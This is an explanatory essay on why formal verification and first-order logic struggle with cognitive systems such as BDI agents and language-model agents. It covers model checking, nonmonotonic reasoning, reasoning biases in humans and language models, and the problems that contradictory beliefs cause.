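# Why Cognitive Systems Are Hard to Verify and Validate with Classical Formal Methods and First-Order Logic

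## Cognitive systems, verification and validation: the basic terms

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must and must not do and proving that it complies. An engineer writes the specification in a logical language and then proves compliance, usually with the help of software. These techniques work well on digital circuits and communication protocols. Cognitive systems, which hold beliefs, pursue goals and choose their own actions, are harder to verify. Researchers give different explanations for this. Some blame the logic, some the number of things such a system might do, and some the fact that nobody can say exactly what a correct system would do.

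### What makes a system cognitive

Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, proposed that the mark of a cognitive system is "flexibility in pursuing the goals of the system", a criterion that does not depend on any one mental faculty. Planning is one way to get that flexibility, and there may be others. A lookup table, which is a finite list of situations with an action for each, is at the opposite extreme. It is very easy to verify because a checker can read every row, but it stops working where the designer cannot foresee the situations. Müller's example was the wrecked reactor at Fukushima, which no robot of the time could deal with unless someone could specify in advance what the inside was like.

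A system that copes in such places needs autonomy, which Müller defined as pursuing goals without input from another agent. Autonomy reduces the makers' control, because the less they put into the system, the less they can predict what it will do. Müller thought this trade-off was worthwhile. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, said more bluntly that flexible use of knowledge may in the end require unpredictable behaviour, whereas engineers who have to guarantee safety want predictable behaviour.

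Gomila and Müller also tightened the definition, so that only a system that learns from its own experience counts as cognitive. That would shut out many of the programs that people have actually verified, whose plans a programmer writes once and for all. For the purposes of verification a middle course works better: a cognitive system pursues goals flexibly by forming beliefs about its surroundings and choosing actions in the light of them. (Müller might object to the second half. A cockroach behaves intelligently, he pointed out, without seeming to select actions at all. But a verifier needs something to check, and beliefs and choices are a reasonable place to look.)

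Three kinds of program fit this description. The first is the BDI agent, which is organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about its environment, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, together with the plans for reaching them. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) apply Müller's criterion to BDI agents in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) find such an agent attractive because it has explicit reasons for its choices, so people can examine it to find out why it acted as it did.

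A cognitive architecture, such as ACT-R or Soar, is a fixed set of memory, rule and perception mechanisms on which researchers build models of thinking. According to *Interdisciplinary Aspects of Cognition*, by Cerone, Fazli and colleagues, researchers most often use these architectures to reproduce psychological experiments. A good model of a tired driver should therefore make the mistakes a tired driver would make, so "correct" here means matching human behaviour, including its errors.

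Agents built on language models are the most recent of the three. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, and the model produces text that names an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. Such an agent need not store a list of beliefs that a verifier could read.

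### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification, or the system itself, meets users' needs. NASA's guidance for systems engineers expresses these as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

A system can pass verification and fail validation. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, so the aircraft's computers locked the thrust reversers, and the spoilers that destroy the wings' lift, until its weight compressed the landing gear struts. The crew had been warned of windshear and came in fast, with the right wing low. According to the official inquiry's account in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the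 left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel brakes, which could not work until the wheels spun up to the equivalent of 72 knots, started about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

The braking software did what its specification required, so no amount of verification would have caught its part in the accident. According to O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, the inquiry found no error in the program; the fault was in the specification, which left out a rare situation. The crew also contributed by switching off the weather radar, accepting more tailwind than the manual allowed and trying to brake when they should have gone around, and water on the runway lengthened the distance they needed to stop.

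In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the crew manual's description of the brakes as diagrams with an exact logical meaning. The manual lists touchdown of the main landing gear as one of the conditions for the spoilers to extend, but the computer has access only to what the sensors register. Ladkin recommended writing every such condition as two variables, one for the event and one for the sensed event. At Warsaw, the two variables had different values for nine seconds. A cognitive system acts on its beliefs all the time, so this gap between event and belief affects everything it does.

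### First-order logic in four lines

First-order logic is the standard logic for describing objects, their properties and their relations, using "all" and "some". A cognitive system may use it to draw conclusions, and a verifier may use it to prove things about the system. A verifier can use classical logic even when the system reasons in some other way.

Here is a derivation about a lift called *a*:

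1. ∀x (Moving(x) → Closed(x)). Premise: every lift that is moving has its door closed.
2. Moving(a). Premise: lift *a* is moving.
3. Moving(a) → Closed(a). From line 1, because what holds of every lift holds of *a*.
4. Closed(a). From lines 2 and 3, by the rule known as modus ponens: given "if P then Q" and P, conclude Q.

Four properties of this logic often come up in arguments about cognitive systems. The definitions of the first three follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*.

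*Entailment.* Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes all the premises true. An interpretation specifies which objects exist and which properties each one has. In first-order logic, the rules of derivation can derive everything the premises entail (completeness, which Kurt Gödel published in 1930) and nothing else (soundness).

*Consistency.* A set of sentences is consistent if no one can derive from it both a sentence and that sentence's negation.

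First-order logic is *monotonic*, meaning that any conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. If we add to lines 1 and 2 that engineers are testing lift *a* with its door wedged open, Closed(a) still follows. It follows even if we add ¬Closed(a), "the door of *a* is not closed", although the premises are then inconsistent. A person would give up line 1 or make an exception to it, but first-order logic has no rule for doing either.

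*Decidability.* A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. The question of whether first-order premises entail a conclusion is undecidable in general, though many narrower questions are decidable.

### What it means for a model to satisfy a property

Logicians write M ⊨ φ, "M satisfies φ", when the sentence φ is true under the interpretation M. In verification, M describes a system's possible states, its starting state, and the steps that lead from one state to another. φ is a property the system should have, and M ⊨ φ means that φ is true of every run that M permits.

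A lift's door controller, for example, has two facts to track: whether the door is open and whether the lift is moving. The lift starts at rest with its door closed. The controller can then open the door or start the motor. While the door is open, it can only close the door, and while the lift is moving, it can only stop the lift. The property to verify is that the door is never open while the lift is moving.

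First-order formulas of the kind shown above describe a single, unchanging state of affairs. Temporal logic adds operators for statements about behaviour over time. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that covers most of the methods below, list four for the common variety called linear temporal logic: "next", "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). The door property needs only one of them:

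□ ¬(open ∧ moving)

The property φ requires that the door is never open while the lift is moving. Two yes-or-no facts make four combinations, and the controller can reach three of them: closed and at rest, open and at rest, and closed and moving. None of the three violates the property, so M satisfies φ. Checking these three states covers every possible run, even though the lift can run forever and make its stops in infinitely many different sequences.

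Now two separate processes share the work. One checks that the lift is at rest and then opens the door, while the other checks that the door is closed and then starts the motor. Each is sensible on its own, but the first process may check, then the second may check, and then the door opens and the motor starts. This four-step sequence is a counterexample, so M no longer satisfies φ. The error depends on unlucky timing, so the lift might work for years before anyone saw it.

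A controller that never opened the door would also satisfy φ. To exclude it, the specification needs a second property, such as □(request → ◇open), which means that whenever someone requests the door, it eventually opens. Temporal logic is one of many options. Fisher, Dennis and Webster match kinds of system with kinds of logic, such as probabilistic logics for uncertain systems and logics of belief for agents with a limited view of their situation. They also point out that a verifier can combine several logics.

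### From testing to theorem proving

Menzies and Pecheur order five methods by the strength of their conclusions and the expertise they require, which generally increase together. They note exceptions to this trend, one of which appears below.

Testing is at the bottom. Engineers feed the system chosen inputs and compare what comes out with what they expected. The result holds for the runs they tried. For a program that responds to a vast range of inputs and carries a long history in its memory, those runs are a tiny sample, and Menzies and Pecheur add that it is very hard to tell how tiny. Testing takes little mathematics but a good deal of labour, often more than writing the software did. Their main example is the Remote Agent, NASA software that took general goals, worked out a plan, carried it out and replanned when equipment failed, all on board the Deep Space One probe some 60 million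 miles from Earth. It had been through a year of extensive tests. In flight in 1999 it froze, because two of its concurrent processes fell into a deadlock under a timing that had never occurred on the ground. (Controllers restarted it two days later and it met all its objectives.)

Runtime verification, or runtime monitoring, checks the events of a running system against a formal property. A tool inserts probes into the program, and a monitor reads the resulting events and raises an alarm when, for example, a temporal formula fails. Monitors need little computing power, so they can handle very large systems. Some also detect suspicious patterns, such as two processes accessing the same data, before anything has gone wrong, though they raise some false alarms. One NASA team monitored the controller of the K9 planetary rover, 35,000 lines of C++, and derived the properties automatically from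 the plan in each test. They found a flaw in how the controller interpreted plans, which also appeared in field trials before they fixed it. A monitor, like a test, covers only the runs that happen, but it can stay in place after the system goes into service and trigger a recovery when something fails.

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it. One technique approximates the range of values each variable can take, which covers every possible run at once. The commercial PolySpace tool colours the code accordingly: green for free of certain errors, red for certain to fail, orange for undecided, and grey for unreachable. Green guarantees only the absence of a fixed list of faults, such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. These are mistakes in any program, so nobody has to write a specification for them. The list doesn't include requirements specific to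 one system, such as "never open while moving". The tools are automatic in principle, but a NASA comparison cited by Menzies and Pecheur found them laborious in practice. They produced too many orange warnings, most of them spurious, and analysts might need a deep understanding of the algorithms to reduce the number. This is why static analysis is an exception to the rising line.

Model checking explores every reachable state of a system, or of a model of it, to see whether a property holds. The three lookups did this for the lift. If the property fails, the tool prints a run that breaks it, which helps in repairing the fault. If the check passes, the property holds on every run of the model, however unlikely the timing.

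The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as a system gains variables or components. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion combinations. This growth is the worst case, and model checkers have ways to avoid it. Some represent whole sets of states as single formulas, some skip orderings of events that make no difference, and some exploit symmetry between identical components. In less than a minute, NASA engineers checked a model with about 10^50 states, which described a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. Every one of those states lay within three steps of the start, and the model's structure suited the tool, advantages that many systems lack.

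When the tricks fail, someone has to simplify the model, and that takes most of the human effort. Menzies and Pecheur divide the work into writing the model and the properties, running the checker, and rewriting the model until the run finishes. Writing the properties can take PhD-level mathematics. For example, the requirement that a lift door open at most twice between two floors becomes a formula with "until" nested several layers deep, though libraries of ready-made patterns now spare engineers some of that work. In 1997 a team at NASA Ames model-checked parts of the component that executed the Remote Agent's plans. The checking took less than a week, but building a model small enough to check took about a month and a half. The team found five concurrency faults. Two years later, the software froze because of a deadlock of exactly the same nature as one of the five, in another part of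 the same component. The episode is good evidence that model checking finds faults that heavy testing misses, but only where someone has built a model.

A simplified model also rests on assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues describe a cruise-control agent that receives up to four facts from its sensors: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each time the agent consults its sensors, the checker has to try all sixteen combinations. Assuming that no driver presses both pedals at once reduces the sixteen combinations to twelve, and the possible input sequences over ten consultations from 1.1 trillion to about 62 billion. But if the agent fails when a driver does press both pedals, the check will still succeed even though the car is unsafe in that situation. Ferrando and colleagues therefore use the assumption both to shrink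 the model and to build a runtime monitor that reports when the assumption is violated.

Theorem proving is the strongest of these methods. A person derives the property from a description of the system by steps that a computer can check. A proof by induction can cover infinitely many states, and in principle the method can address any property that mathematics can express. The guarantee is only as good as the description. When Menzies and Pecheur wrote, an expert had to guide the proof by hand, and they reported that industry considered the method inapplicable outside small designs. They expected automatic proof strategies to change that view, which is now the most dated part of their survey.

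### The claim under examination

The claim is that these methods, and the first-order logic behind many of them, are poorly suited to cognitive systems. Menzies and Pecheur agree that AI software has features that defeat conventional checking, but they argue that enough other methods are available to check it. Many AI programs also run directly from an abstract model of their domain, which makes verification easier because a verifier can translate that model for a checker instead of reconstructing one from the code. The propellant plant was one such case.

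Those who press the claim propose five causes:

1. Cognitive systems reason by defaults and withdraw conclusions when they learn more, which a monotonic logic does not allow.
2. They hold contradictory beliefs, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.
3. They are nondeterministic, meaning that more than one next step is possible from the same described state, and the behaviours multiply faster than anyone can check them.
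4. Nobody has written a precise specification of what they should do, and without one verification has nothing to check against.
5. They learn, so the system in use next month may no longer be the one that passed.

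## How human-like reasoning differs from first-order logic

The complaint that cognitive systems withdraw their conclusions began with experiments on people. Since the 1960s, psychologists have given adults short problems that have a definite answer in classical logic, and on some of them most adults give a different answer. A system built to reason as people do, or trained on what people have written, may depart from logic in the same ways.

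### Experiments on people

In Peter Wason's selection task, a participant sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must pick the cards that need turning over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel with an odd number behind it breaks the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Stenning and van Lambalgen's *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* reports that typically 45% of people choose A and 4, 35% choose A alone, and 5% choose A and 7.

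The same people do much better with other content. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Sakama, 2023) describes a version in which the cards show beer, coke, 16 and 22, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Almost 75% of participants correctly choose beer and 16. Both rules seem to have the form ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)), so a reasoner that used only this form would find them equally easy.

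Some of the errors look quite superficial. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) describes matching bias, the tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions. When the experimenter adds a "not" to the second half of the rule, people tend to choose the same cards as before, but those are now the right ones.

Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, tested an inference that almost nobody gets wrong. All her participants learned that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write. Some also learned that she will study there if she has a textbook to read, and others learned instead that she will study there if the library stays open. Byrne then gave them a fact, such as that the woman has an essay to write, and asked what had to follow: she will study late in the library, she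 will not, or she may or may not. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas (2020), in *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task*, list the share of participants who drew each conclusion.

| Conditions mentioned | Essay, so library (valid) | No library, so no essay (valid) | Library, so essay (invalid) | No essay, so no library (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 96% | 92% | 71% | 46% |
| Essay, textbook | 96% | 96% | 13% | 4% |
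| Essay, library open | 38% | 33% | 54% | 63% |

The drop from 96% to 38% is the suppression effect. People who heard about opening hours had all the premises the others had, so in a monotonic logic the conclusion should still follow. Mentioning the textbook improved people's logic, since it made them less likely to draw two invalid conclusions and didn't affect the valid ones. Later studies replicated the effect, though it was usually smaller. Stenning and van Lambalgen cite a larger experiment in which 90% of people accepted the plain argument and 60% accepted it when opening hours were mentioned. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, reviewed the experiments and found that about half of participants accept the argument with a further condition of this kind. They add that the effect persists when the instructions ask only whether the conclusion must be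 true if the premises are.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. The same premises do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, even though everybody believes that. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to judge arguments like these. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not.

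### Language models show the same effects

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten language models for belief bias on 1,280 syllogisms. One valid example is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore, some dogs are cats." Aristotle's logic accepts this argument, but first-order logic needs the extra premise that there are some canines. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of the valid ones with an implausible conclusion.

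Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias as the average gain in accuracy when plausibility points to the right answer. A reasoner that ignores plausibility scores 0, and one that relies only on plausibility scores 1. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 when it answered directly and 0.10 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Qwen3-14B, a newer model, scored 0.21 and 0.01, respectively. The same formula gives 0.47 for the human results from 1983, though those came from different problems.

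They also looked for the bias inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over the arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average over those it judged invalid, which gives a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction in the same way, using statements the model judged true or false. The two directions were similar, and adding the "true" direction to a model's activity changed its verdicts on validity. This is fairly strong evidence that these models confuse validity with truth, since the intervention changed the verdicts while the arguments stayed the same.

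Abe and colleagues gave the selection task to nine models. Half of their 160 problems used "must" rules like the drinking rule, and half used descriptive rules. Every model did better on the "must" rules, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. Without worked examples, gpt-oss-120b, one of the best models, solved all of the "must" problems and 70% of the descriptive ones. The mistakes broadly fitted matching bias, but the four models trained to reason tended to make the opposite error on descriptive rules. All the models in these two studies are open-weight and have at most 120 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence for the kind of error than for how often the strongest systems of 2026 make it.

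Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace such biases to human errors in the training text, to the design of the networks, and to feedback from biased human raters. They warn that a bias reduced in one context often returns in another. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition on syllogisms that penalized systems for letting believability affect their verdicts. One way around the problem is to have a separate program judge validity. In the entry that *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) presents, a language model translates each sentence into first-order logic, and a classical theorem prover, Prover9, decides whether the argument is valid. Believability cannot influence the prover, which works only on symbols, but it could still influence the translation.

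### Birds, penguins and the closed world

The suppression effect has a standard miniature in AI. A system holds that birds fly, and it learns that Tweety is a bird. In first-order logic:

1. ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))
2. Bird(tweety)
3. Flies(tweety). From lines 1 and 2.

Then the system learns that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins do not fly:

4. Penguin(tweety)
5. ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x))
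6. ¬Flies(tweety). From lines 4 and 5.

Line 3 still follows, so the system now holds a contradiction, and classical logic lets it derive any statement from that. Rewriting line 1 as ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) → Flies(x)) removes the contradiction, but the system can then no longer conclude that Tweety flies just from knowing that he is a bird. It must first prove that he is not a penguin. Ostriches and birds with broken wings need exceptions too, each with its own proof, and nobody can finish the list. A person assumes that Tweety is an ordinary bird until something suggests otherwise. This is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a reasoner can withdraw an earlier conclusion in light of new information.

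Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, adds rules of a new kind to first-order logic:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

The rule is that if x is a bird, and x flying is consistent with everything else the system has concluded, the system concludes that x flies. When the system is told only that Tweety is a bird, the rule applies and the system concludes that Tweety flies. Once lines 4 and 5 are added, the system can derive ¬Flies(tweety), so the consistency test fails and the rule does not apply. The system then concludes, without contradiction, that Tweety does not fly.

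Logic programming gets the same result from the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the program cannot derive as false. Stenning and van Lambalgen point out that people do this with railway timetables: if the timetable lists no train between 5 pm and 5:10 pm, they assume that there isn't one. Here is a program about Tweety, where the arrow means "if":

- flies ← bird ∧ ¬abnormal
- abnormal ← penguin
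- bird ← penguin
- bird

To conclude that Tweety flies, the computer needs "bird", which the program states as a fact, and "not abnormal". It can derive "abnormal" only from "penguin", which the program does not state, so the derivation fails. The computer therefore treats "abnormal" as false and concludes that Tweety flies. If the line "penguin" is added, the computer can derive "abnormal" and can no longer derive "flies", so "flies" is false under the closed-world assumption. Adding a new exception takes one extra line, such as abnormal ← ostrich, and leaves the main rule unchanged.

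### Believing everything that follows

First-order logic also sets no limit on how far a reasoner can follow the consequences of its beliefs, which causes trouble when someone uses logic to describe what an agent believes. The standard logic of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962, represents an agent's beliefs by the set of possible worlds that it has not ruled out. The agent believes any statement that is true in all of those worlds. Suppose that it believes P and believes "if P then Q". Both are true in all of those worlds, so Q is too, and the agent believes Q. The same argument works for any consequence, however long the proof, and this problem is called logical omniscience. For example, an agent that believes the rules of chess already believes the correct answer to whether White can force a win.

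People accept some valid inferences more readily than others. Cariani and Rips report that 89% to 100% of adults, depending on the study, accept modus ponens, but only 41% to 81% accept modus tollens, the equally valid step from "if P then Q" and not-Q to not-P. Language models also handle some argument forms better than others, and *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that both people and models are most accurate on modus ponens.

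Assuming logical omniscience can lead a verifier to prove that an unsafe system is safe. Suppose a car's controller has two beliefs that together entail that the road is blocked, and the verifier uses Hintikka's logic to prove that the car will brake. The proof assumes that the controller has drawn the conclusion, but the real program may not have drawn it yet, or may have no rule for drawing it. To avoid this, Kurt Konolige proposed in the 1980s giving the modelled agent a limited set of inference rules, so that it believes only what those rules produce. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern restricted explicit belief to statements of which the agent is aware. If a BDI agent stores its beliefs as a finite list, a verifier can use the simpler method of reasoning about what is on the list.

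### The case against logic in AI, and a reply

In an appendix to *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Marvin Minsky argued that adding an axiom to a logical system can add theorems but never remove them, so there is no direct way to tell the system which conclusions it should not draw. He objected to separating facts from advice on how to use them, and doubted that ordinary knowledge breaks up into many small statements that are each true on their own. He also did not think that an intelligent system needed to be consistent.

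Researchers developed default logic and its relatives, mostly around 1980, in response to Minsky's point about axioms. Drew McDermott helped invent one of these logics, but later attacked the whole plan of writing down common sense as axioms first and leaving the programs for later, in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). The plan makes sense only if a large part of thinking is deduction, and McDermott thought that most of it is not. For example, a doctor's diagnosis explains the symptoms but cannot be deduced from them.

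McDermott also did not think that nonmonotonic logic could make the plan to formalise common sense work. He and Steve Hanks had examined a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man who is alive. The default is that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and the intended outcome is that the gun stays loaded and the man dies. But the leading nonmonotonic logics equally allowed an outcome in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the man survives. Each outcome breaks the default once, and nothing in the logics favoured the sensible one. Later systems handle this example, but McDermott had the more general worry that the people who wrote the axioms could not tell what followed from them until they had laboriously worked it out.

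Other critics want to base reasoning on something they think is closer to human thought. Kakas and Michael (2016), in *Cognitive Systems*, propose building assistants on argumentation, in which a conclusion holds if the arguments for it can counter the arguments against it. They say argumentation can reproduce classical reasoning as a special case, so they see it as extending classical logic rather than replacing it.

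Stenning and van Lambalgen defend logic by arguing that there is more than one. On their account, people first work out what a speaker means, including how to read "if", and then draw conclusions. They quote a notice from the London Underground. Its first sentence is an instruction to press the alarm button in an emergency, and its second is a statement that the driver will stop if any part of the train is in a station. If the second sentence were literally true, the train could never leave a station. Together, the sentences are intended to mean that the driver will stop if someone presses the button and part of the train is in a station.

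They read Byrne's sentences in the same way, as "if she has an essay, and nothing abnormal is the case, she will study late in the library". The sentence about opening hours brings to mind something abnormal, a closed library. The combined meaning becomes:

library ↔ essay ∧ open

Nobody has said whether the library is open, so we can't conclude that she will be there just because she has an essay to write, and people are right to withdraw that conclusion. Having a textbook to read suggests no new obstacle, so in that case the conclusion stands. The closed-world assumption also explains a fallacy. If an essay is the only known reason for her to be in the library, then she won't be there when she has no essay to write, as 46% of Byrne's participants concluded.

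In their view, Wason was wrong to suppose that his task had one obviously correct answer. Many people read "if" as allowing exceptions, and on that reading no card can refute the rule. The drinking rule is easier because each drinker either complies or does not, whatever the others do. With a descriptive rule, what is behind one card can make it pointless to turn over another. If there is a 7 behind the A, the rule is already false, and there is no need to turn over the card showing 7.

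A fair worry is that this makes every answer logical in some logic or other. Stenning and van Lambalgen reply that once a person's reading is fixed, mathematics determines what follows from it, so a wrong guess about the reading gives wrong predictions. People can also contradict their own reading, which counts as an error. Byrne's percentages leave a bigger gap, because they are group averages and do not show that any one person follows a single logic throughout. Cariani and Rips also explain the same data without a nonmonotonic logic. They propose that "if A then B" is true when B holds in every relevant situation in which A holds. Mentioning opening hours makes more situations relevant, including some where the library is closed. The original premise is then no longer acceptable, so they can keep the ordinary standard of validity. The experiments do not settle which account is right, but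 on either one the material conditional of first-order logic is a poor translation of "if".

### The logic of the system and the logic of the verifier

All of this concerns the logic of the system, the rules by which it draws its own conclusions. The logic of the verifier is the one in which someone proves things about the system, and it can be classical even when the system's logic is not. The Tweety program shows how. To reason about it, a verifier can write out what logicians call its completion: gather all the rules for each statement, replace "if" with "if and only if", and mark as false any statement that has no rule. Before the news about the penguin, the completion simplifies to:

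- flies ↔ (bird ∧ ¬abnormal)
- abnormal ↔ penguin
- bird ↔ true
- penguin ↔ false

Classical logic now derives "flies" in a few steps. Adding the line "penguin" to the program changes the last line of the completion to penguin ↔ true, and classical logic then derives "not flies". Monotonicity guarantees that a conclusion still follows when someone adds a premise, but here the verifier has replaced one. The verifier ends up with two theorems that stay true whatever anyone learns about Tweety: the original program concludes that he flies, and the program with "penguin" added concludes that he does not.

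Ordinary mathematics can also prove more general theorems about reasoners that break the rules of classical logic. Stenning and van Lambalgen state that a propositional program of this kind with *n* rules reaches its final conclusions in at most *n* + 1 rounds of applying them. Sakama formalises the invalid step from "library" to "essay" as a default and proves that adding it to a program never introduces a contradictory outcome. Hanks and McDermott used ordinary reasoning about the gun example to show that certain systems allow a conclusion nobody intended, which is much like finding a bug during verification.

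So the claim fails in its most sweeping form, that a monotonic logic can prove nothing about a system that changes its mind. A belief that comes and goes is no more a contradiction than a lift door that opens and closes. A verifier can require

□ (believes_penguin → ¬believes_flies)

and check it like any other temporal property. Logical omniscience is likewise no reason to give up, because the fault lies in one way of describing agents, and the verifier can choose another.

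First-order logic on its own is a bad choice for a system that must act on default assumptions, for the reasons Minsky gave. But he and McDermott were writing about how to build such systems, and their arguments do not apply to proving things about them.

Defaults also make verification more work. If a monotonic reasoner provably draws a conclusion from ten facts, it also draws that conclusion from every larger set that contains them. A default reasoner may withdraw the conclusion when a fact is added. In Sakama's example, a train is assumed to arrive on time unless there is an accident, so adding the fact that there was an accident overturns the conclusion. The verifier therefore has to consider every fact that might be added, or prove that the ones left out don't affect the conclusion.

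Nonmonotonic logics also differ in how far a computer can work out their consequences. In first-order logic, a program can list every consequence of a set of premises, although by Church's theorem no program can always decide whether a given sentence will appear on the list. For default logic built on full first-order logic, no program can produce such a list in every case, because each default requires a consistency test that no algorithm can always carry out. Simple logic programs like the one about Tweety avoid this test.

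The verifier also needs a statement of the system's logic. The logic of the Tweety example can be stated in four lines, but nobody has written down the rules by which Qwen2.5-32B accepts 61% of one kind of valid argument and all of another. The model's underlying arithmetic is exact, and a verifier can reason about it classically, but the model contains no stated rule of inference that a proof could start from.

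## Contradictory beliefs

A default reasoner withdraws a conclusion to avoid a contradiction. Many systems end up with contradictory beliefs anyway, because their sources disagree. Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine through a fire door, and it holds four beliefs:

- open. The camera reports that the door is open.
- locked. The building's door system reports that the door is locked.
- locked → ¬open. The programmer's rule is that a locked door is not open.
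- wet. A sensor reports that the floor is wet.

This could easily happen, since a closed glass door can look open to a camera.

### From one contradiction to everything

The second and third beliefs entail ¬open, which contradicts the first. In classical logic that is enough to prove any statement whatever. Let Q be "the corridor is empty":

1. open. A belief.
2. ¬open. From "locked" and the rule.
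3. open ∨ Q. From line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true.
4. Q. From lines 2 and 3: at least one of "open" and Q is true, and "open" is not.

Logicians call this explosion. The derivation works for any Q, so the same four lines also prove that the corridor is full of people.

Each plan of a BDI agent has a condition for using it. In classical logic, contradictory beliefs entail all of these conditions, so an agent that acted on whatever its beliefs entailed would have no way to choose between plans. The robot would have grounds to drive at full speed, stand still and sound the fire alarm. It could also conclude that it had already delivered the medicine and drop the goal.

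Few programs would derive an arbitrary Q this way, because few take the step in line 3. A program that only applies its own rules would derive ¬open and stop. The danger is greater for a system that passes its beliefs to a theorem prover. Provers such as Prover9 try to prove Q by adding ¬Q to the premises and searching for a contradiction. The robot's beliefs already contain one, so the search can succeed whatever Q is.

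Inconsistent beliefs can do harm even without explosion. In *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, Qu and Veres (2018) describe an unmanned vehicle that hits an obstacle because it misperceives its surroundings and wrongly believes that every way around would cause more damage. They also show how a person could deliberately create a contradiction for a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid it to let any human come to harm. The person orders the robot to kill someone else and threatens suicide if it refuses.

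### Why an agent cannot simply stay consistent

An agent could try to avoid contradictions by checking every new belief against its old ones. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak worked out how much computation this would take if the agent used a truth table. Each line of the table assigns true or false to every basic proposition, and the beliefs are consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. With *n* independent propositions, the table has 2ⁿ lines.

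Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that has been running since the big bang. The arithmetic is as follows:

- Light travels about 3 × 10¹⁰ centimetres per second, and a proton is about 10⁻¹³ centimetres across. The crossing takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer checks about 3 × 10²³ lines per second.
- Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
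- Multiplying the two gives about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines.
- 2¹³⁷ is about 1.7 × 10⁴¹, and 2¹³⁸ is about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

The computer could therefore finish the table for 137 propositions but not for 138. (Cherniak's crossing time of 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds is too long, but his count of lines per second is about right. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit to 136.) Each extra proposition doubles the table, so a million such computers working together could handle only about twenty more propositions. This calculation was part of Cherniak's wider argument that nobody could debug a program for a whole human mind.

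One reply is that 138 propositions is not a practical limit, because truth tables are an inefficient method and nobody has to use them. A satisfiability solver searches for one assignment of truth values that makes all the beliefs true. It picks a value for one proposition and works out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it records which choices caused it, so that it never tries that combination again. One such record can rule out an enormous number of truth-table lines. Engineers routinely solve industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of propositions this way, and some with millions. These problems have a structure that the solver can exploit, such as propositions that interact with only a few others. A robot's beliefs probably have similar structure, since facts about a fire door have little to do with facts about the pharmacy's stock.

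No known method is fast on every instance, however. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so such a method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none has been found. Most solvers rely on a kind of inference called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove the obvious fact that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot fit into *n* holes without sharing. A designer can reasonably expect the consistency check to be fast but cannot guarantee it, so a robot that has to decide within a tenth of a second needs a rule for what to do when the check runs out of time.

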